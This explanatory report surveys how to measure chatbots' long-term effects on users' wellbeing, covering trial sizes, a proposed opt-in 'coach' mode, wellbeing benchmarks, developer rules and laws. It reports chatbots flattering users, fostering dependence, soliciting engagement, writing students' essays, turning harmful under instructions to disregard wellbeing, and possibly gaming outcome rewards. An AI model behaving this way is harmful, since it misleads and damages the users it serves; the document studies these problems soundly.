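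A rough formula shows how serious the problem is. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of $\delta$ between two randomly assigned groups, researchers need about

$$n=\frac{16\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

people in each, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the outcome. If life satisfaction has a standard deviation of 2 points, and a year with one version of a chatbot instead of another changes it by 0.1, they need 6,400 people per group. But if that 0.1 comes equally from 1,000 answers, each answer contributes 0.0001, and measuring the effect of a single one would take 6.4 billion people per group.

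Developers can therefore learn whether a version of a chatbot is good for people much more easily than they can learn which of its answers are good for them. It would be easier to test similar answers as a group. For instance, developers could have the chatbot challenge some users' plans more often than others', then compare how the two groups fare. They would have to choose the users at random, because people whose plans need challenging may be more likely to do badly whatever the chatbot says.

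Credit assignment, or determining which actions led to a result, is hard even when a task clearly succeeds or fails. *From Outcomes to Actions* (2026) trains AI agents on long tasks by comparing their early actions with the ones they would choose after seeing the final result. The method made training less noisy. Using it on a conversation about a marriage would require estimating how much the model's advice affected the marriage.

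### A mode for long-term wellbeing

*Position* (Anderson, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers offer at least one opt-in version of their chatbot meant to serve users' long-term wellbeing. Developers would train and judge this version on outcomes such as less regret and steady progress towards a user's goals. Ordinary preference training would remain the default for tasks like coding.

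Users would also choose a role for the chatbot. A concierge does what they ask, a collaborator thinks a problem through with them, and a coach challenges them. When the chatbot pushes back, it would briefly explain why, and the user could overrule it or switch roles.

Anderson and colleagues suggest three kinds of training signal, ranked by cost. In their example, a woman keeps asking whether a man's ambiguous messages mean he is interested. "They're probably just busy" may be a reasonable reply once, but after several weeks it may keep her from facing the answer.

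The easiest signal to collect is a score for how much each reply does things that psychologists associate with wellbeing, such as helping someone see another person's point of view. Someone still has to check whether these scores predict how people fare.

A more expensive option is to train a second model to predict the eventual outcome from the conversation so far, and to reward each reply by how much it changes the prediction. Suppose the model predicts 6 out of 10 at the start, 5 after the chatbot says the man is probably busy, and 7 after the chatbot asks what she would tell a friend in her position. The first reply gets −1 and the second gets +2. The rewards add up to the change in the prediction from start to finish, so the chatbot can't increase its total reward by upsetting her and then comforting her. But the prediction is a surrogate, and training a chatbot to raise it can cause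 the same problems as training on a surrogate index.

The most expensive signal comes from comparing whole conversations by how they turned out, so the developer doesn't have to work out how much each reply contributed. The developer still has to collect the outcomes, and without random assignment, the conversations that turn out best may be those whose users were luckiest.

Rewarding outcomes directly can also go wrong. A chatbot rewarded for users' progress towards their goals could encourage them to set easy ones. A chatbot rewarded for reducing regret could persuade users that they had chosen well even when they hadn't.

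The argument for changing current chatbots rests partly on evidence, including the experiments in which sycophantic chatbots made people less willing to make amends after a quarrel. The conference abstract of *Position* also states that preference-trained models are about 40 per cent more likely to reinforce incorrect beliefs, but the paper's section on sycophancy doesn't repeat or support that figure. The paper's accounts of people developing delusions come from news reports. Anderson and colleagues haven't built or tested the proposed mode, so nobody knows whether a coach would leave users better off than a concierge.

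### Alignment myopia

Denton and colleagues, who work at Google, call developers' focus on immediate satisfaction "alignment myopia". They compare AI's present benefits with its possible later harms in four areas of life. The table here condenses their table and adds a column on the strength of the evidence for each risk.

| Area | Value now | Risk later | Evidence for the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
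| Thinking | Less effort and faster work | Weaker skills and poorer learning | Randomised trials on learning; weaker studies of experts |
| Relationships | Advice and company | Weaker social skills and withdrawal | A small drop in social satisfaction over three weeks; little on skills |
| Emotions | Comfort at any hour | Dependence and less resilience | Growing attachment over a month, with little change in general wellbeing |
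| Identity and agency | Confidence and room to explore who one is | Less trust in one's own judgement; delusions | Mostly transcripts, interviews and case reports |

The paper reviews existing research and reports no new data. Its claims about society are the most speculative. For example, Denton and colleagues suggest that if people take their grief and anger to chatbots, communities may lose the shared feeling that leads to civic action. They cite a 2015 book on how emotion shapes public life, which was published years before such chatbots existed.

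Their argument is stronger when it draws on the history of recommender systems. Platforms that switched from optimising for clicks to optimising for "long-term value" mostly measured that value by whether users kept coming back. A chatbot developer could make the same mistake and count a user who dislikes the chatbot but can't stop using it as a long-term success.

Denton and colleagues want developers to turn evidence from long studies into training objectives, but they don't say how. They acknowledge that such evidence is hard to trace to particular model behaviour and usually arrives after a model is finished.

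### Following people for months

A developer can avoid much of the credit-assignment problem by testing whole versions of a chatbot. When it releases a new version, it could keep a random group of users on the old one and, six months later, ask both groups about their lives. If users of the new version fared worse, a third group, paid to use no chatbot, would help to show whether the new version had harmed them or only helped them less than the old one.

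Researchers need to follow up people who quit. If they can't reach a fifth of a group, its true average on a 0 to 10 scale could lie anywhere in a 2-point range, which is twenty times the 0.1-point effect they are looking for. The missing people are also likely to differ from those who stayed. Some will have quit because the chatbot upset them, and others because it solved their problem.

Random assignment is harder for a mode that people choose, because people who choose a coach may already be more determined to change. The developer could randomly invite some users to try it. Suppose 30 per cent of the invited users switch to the mode, against 10 per cent of the others, and the invited group is 0.02 points more satisfied on average. If the invitation itself doesn't affect anyone's satisfaction, the mode raised satisfaction by 0.02 ÷ 0.2, or 0.1 points, among people who switched because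 of it. Detecting a 0.02-point difference between the groups would take about 160,000 people per group, which only large companies could manage.

### What wellbeing benchmarks can detect

Benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests for AI models, are far quicker than tracking users' later outcomes. Usually, one model scores another's answers. *Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (2025) scores answers partly on whether they consider long-term effects, but an answer can mention these effects and still be bad advice. The benchmark also gives credit for strongly persuading users to act on its principles, which someone worried about paternalism might consider a fault.

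*INTIMA* (2025) sorts replies by whether they encourage a user to treat the chatbot as a companion, maintain boundaries, or do neither. It tests one reply at a time, so it would miss a chatbot that starts with clear boundaries and gradually gives them up.

*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) tested for this kind of drift. A language model played four adults, including a recently widowed retiree who begins with small talk. Over up to twelve exchanges, the simulated user increasingly treated the chatbot as a person, grew attached to it, came to depend on it, or did all three. In a control condition, the user did none of these. According to the main judge, also a language model, six of the eight chatbots reinforced the relationship significantly more under all three pressures than in the control.

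A second judge model scored the same 800 conversations. The two judges' scores had a correlation of 0.80 overall but an average of only 0.47 within a single chatbot's conversations, and they led to opposite conclusions in 10 of 24 planned comparisons. The scores matched on which chatbots were worse, but often differed on what made a particular chatbot worse, which is what a developer needs to know to fix its own model.

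MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* presents the broadest of these benchmarks. It tests ten models in 48,540 simulated conversations, in which the user often pushes the model towards bad behaviour. Models did what the benchmark's designers wanted in 68.7 per cent of tests for good behaviour, but avoided bad behaviour in only 53.1 per cent of tests for it. They did worst on learning and skills, often doing students' thinking for them. In one conversation, a model first asked for a student's ideas but ended up writing the whole essay.

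Companies that build products on these models can also change how the models behave. Digital Watch's *AI models face new test on safeguarding human well-being* describes HumaneBench, which tests models in 800 situations. Two thirds of the models became harmful when given simple instructions to disregard people's wellbeing.

Simulated users may also be too easy to please. *CompanionBench* (2026) uses simulated users that are trained on messages from real people and disclose more or less depending on how the chatbot treats them. This helps to distinguish a chatbot that earns someone's trust from one that merely sounds warm.

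Benchmarks are good at catching known bad behaviour before release, but those that use simulated users can't measure later welfare. MIT Media Lab says a model can pass its test of supporting people's agency without making anyone more autonomous. *Positive Alignment* (2026) suggests asking real users whether a conversation changed their sense of autonomy, competence and connection to others, and using the answers to predict how they will fare. That would be an improvement if researchers first showed that the answers predict later welfare.

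### Developers' own rules

Anthropic's constitution, which describes how the company wants Claude to behave, says that technology can "serve people's short-term impulses at the expense of their long-term interests". Anthropic wants people to return to Claude only as they would to "a trusted person who cares about our wellbeing". OpenAI's Model Spec, its rules for model behaviour, says the assistant exists to "help the user, not flatter them or agree with them all the time". In October 2025, OpenAI added a section on respecting users' real-world ties, which discourages behaviour that could isolate people or make them emotionally reliant on the model.

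A rule does little unless somebody tests whether the model follows it. OpenAI's Model Spec already included a rule against sycophancy when the company released the flattering version of GPT-4o without a test for sycophancy.

More recent evidence on engagement is also discouraging. In ImpactBench's emotional conversations, models avoided soliciting further engagement only 1.7 per cent of the time. The ten models included Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, and if all ten had the same number of tests, none can have passed more than 17 per cent of them. But these were stress tests, and MIT Media Lab says several of its definitions are still under review. If the test counts any closing question as soliciting engagement, it would also fail a good counsellor who ended with a question.

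Developers seem able to change this behaviour. Singh and colleagues found that models from the same company behaved much more alike than models from different companies, which suggests that training choices matter more than a model's size. They tested only two models from each of four companies, so this conclusion is tentative.

### Laws and lawsuits

China's rules on human-like AI services took effect on 15 July 2026. The December 2025 draft from the country's internet regulator covered systems that imitate human personality and interact with people emotionally. It required companies to watch for signs of harmful use, such as addiction, and to intervene. If a user seemed at risk of self-harm, a human operator would have to take over the conversation. Companies would also need users' explicit consent before training on their conversations.

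The draft went further than most laws in making companies look for harm as it develops. But a company can see only what users type, and it may mistake a lonely person's main comfort for an addiction. The draft also banned content that the authorities consider harmful to national interests and required training data to reflect "core socialist values", so it protected the state's aims as well as users' welfare.

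California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, is narrower. Companies that run companion chatbots must have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts, and must tell users who might mistake the chatbot for a person that it is an AI. At least every three hours, they must remind users they know to be minors to take a break. From July 2027, companies must also report how often they referred users to crisis services, but not whether the referrals helped. An earlier version of the bill would have required companies to take steps against unpredictable rewards and other ways of encouraging more use, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill.

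The European Union's AI Act bans manipulative techniques that seriously distort people's decisions and cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. A regulator would struggle to prove this for a chatbot whose effects build up over a year and vary between users. The EU has acted more directly on social media. In February 2026, the European Commission reached a preliminary view that TikTok's addictive design, including infinite scrolling and autoplay, breaches the Digital Services Act. This preliminary view suggests that regulators can challenge a design without proving what it did to a particular user.

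American courts have mostly dealt with severe cases. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the family of a fourteen-year-old boy who died by suicide alleged that a chatbot he had become romantically attached to encouraged him. In January 2026, the parties agreed in principle to settle that case and four others about harm to young people, according to *CompanionBench*. A settlement doesn't establish what caused a death, and it leaves no ruling for other companies to follow. Lawsuits also can't do much about a small drop in satisfaction across millions of users, because no user could show that a chatbot caused their own drop.

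Public pressure can change products. In late 2025, Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its chatbots. This may have protected some teenagers and deprived others of a source of comfort. Researchers could have found out by surveying those users before the change and following them afterwards.

### Cost, privacy and free choice

The surveys would be cheap for a large developer, since paying £20 each to two groups of 6,400 people would cost £256,000. The delay is a bigger problem. Developers replace models so quickly that a model tested for a year before release could be nearly out of date when it came out. A developer can release the model and keep following a comparison group, but most users will already have used the model by the time the developer detects any harm. A company that makes its chatbot franker may also lose customers to one that doesn't, which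 is a reason for a law that applies to all companies.

Privacy is a more serious objection, because measuring later outcomes means finding out what people did after a conversation. Gebreegziabher and colleagues kept participants' browsing history on their own devices and asked permission each time they wanted to see part of it. Even so, one participant found the research "a bit personal". A survey that people can decline is much less intrusive than continuous monitoring. Anderson and colleagues want follow-up to be voluntary and minimal. But they also want the wellbeing mode to flag repeated requests for reassurance, growing distress and lost sleep, which requires the chatbot to keep a record of these problems over time.

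Asking for consent protects privacy but can make the evidence less representative, because people who agree to share their data may differ from those who refuse. People who are ashamed of how much they use a chatbot, for example, may be especially likely to refuse.

One objection is that adults may prefer a chatbot that flatters them, and developers have no right to overrule that preference. Making the wellbeing mode optional mostly answers this, though Anderson and colleagues acknowledge that defaults and labels would still influence people's choices. However, many people prefer a sycophantic chatbot, so those who would benefit most from the wellbeing mode may never choose it.

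Someone who chooses a coach may still switch back to a concierge just when the coach is most useful, for example when it questions a resignation letter she wants to send that night. A wellbeing mode could let users set a one-day delay in advance for switching it off, much like the app limits that reduced people's social media use.
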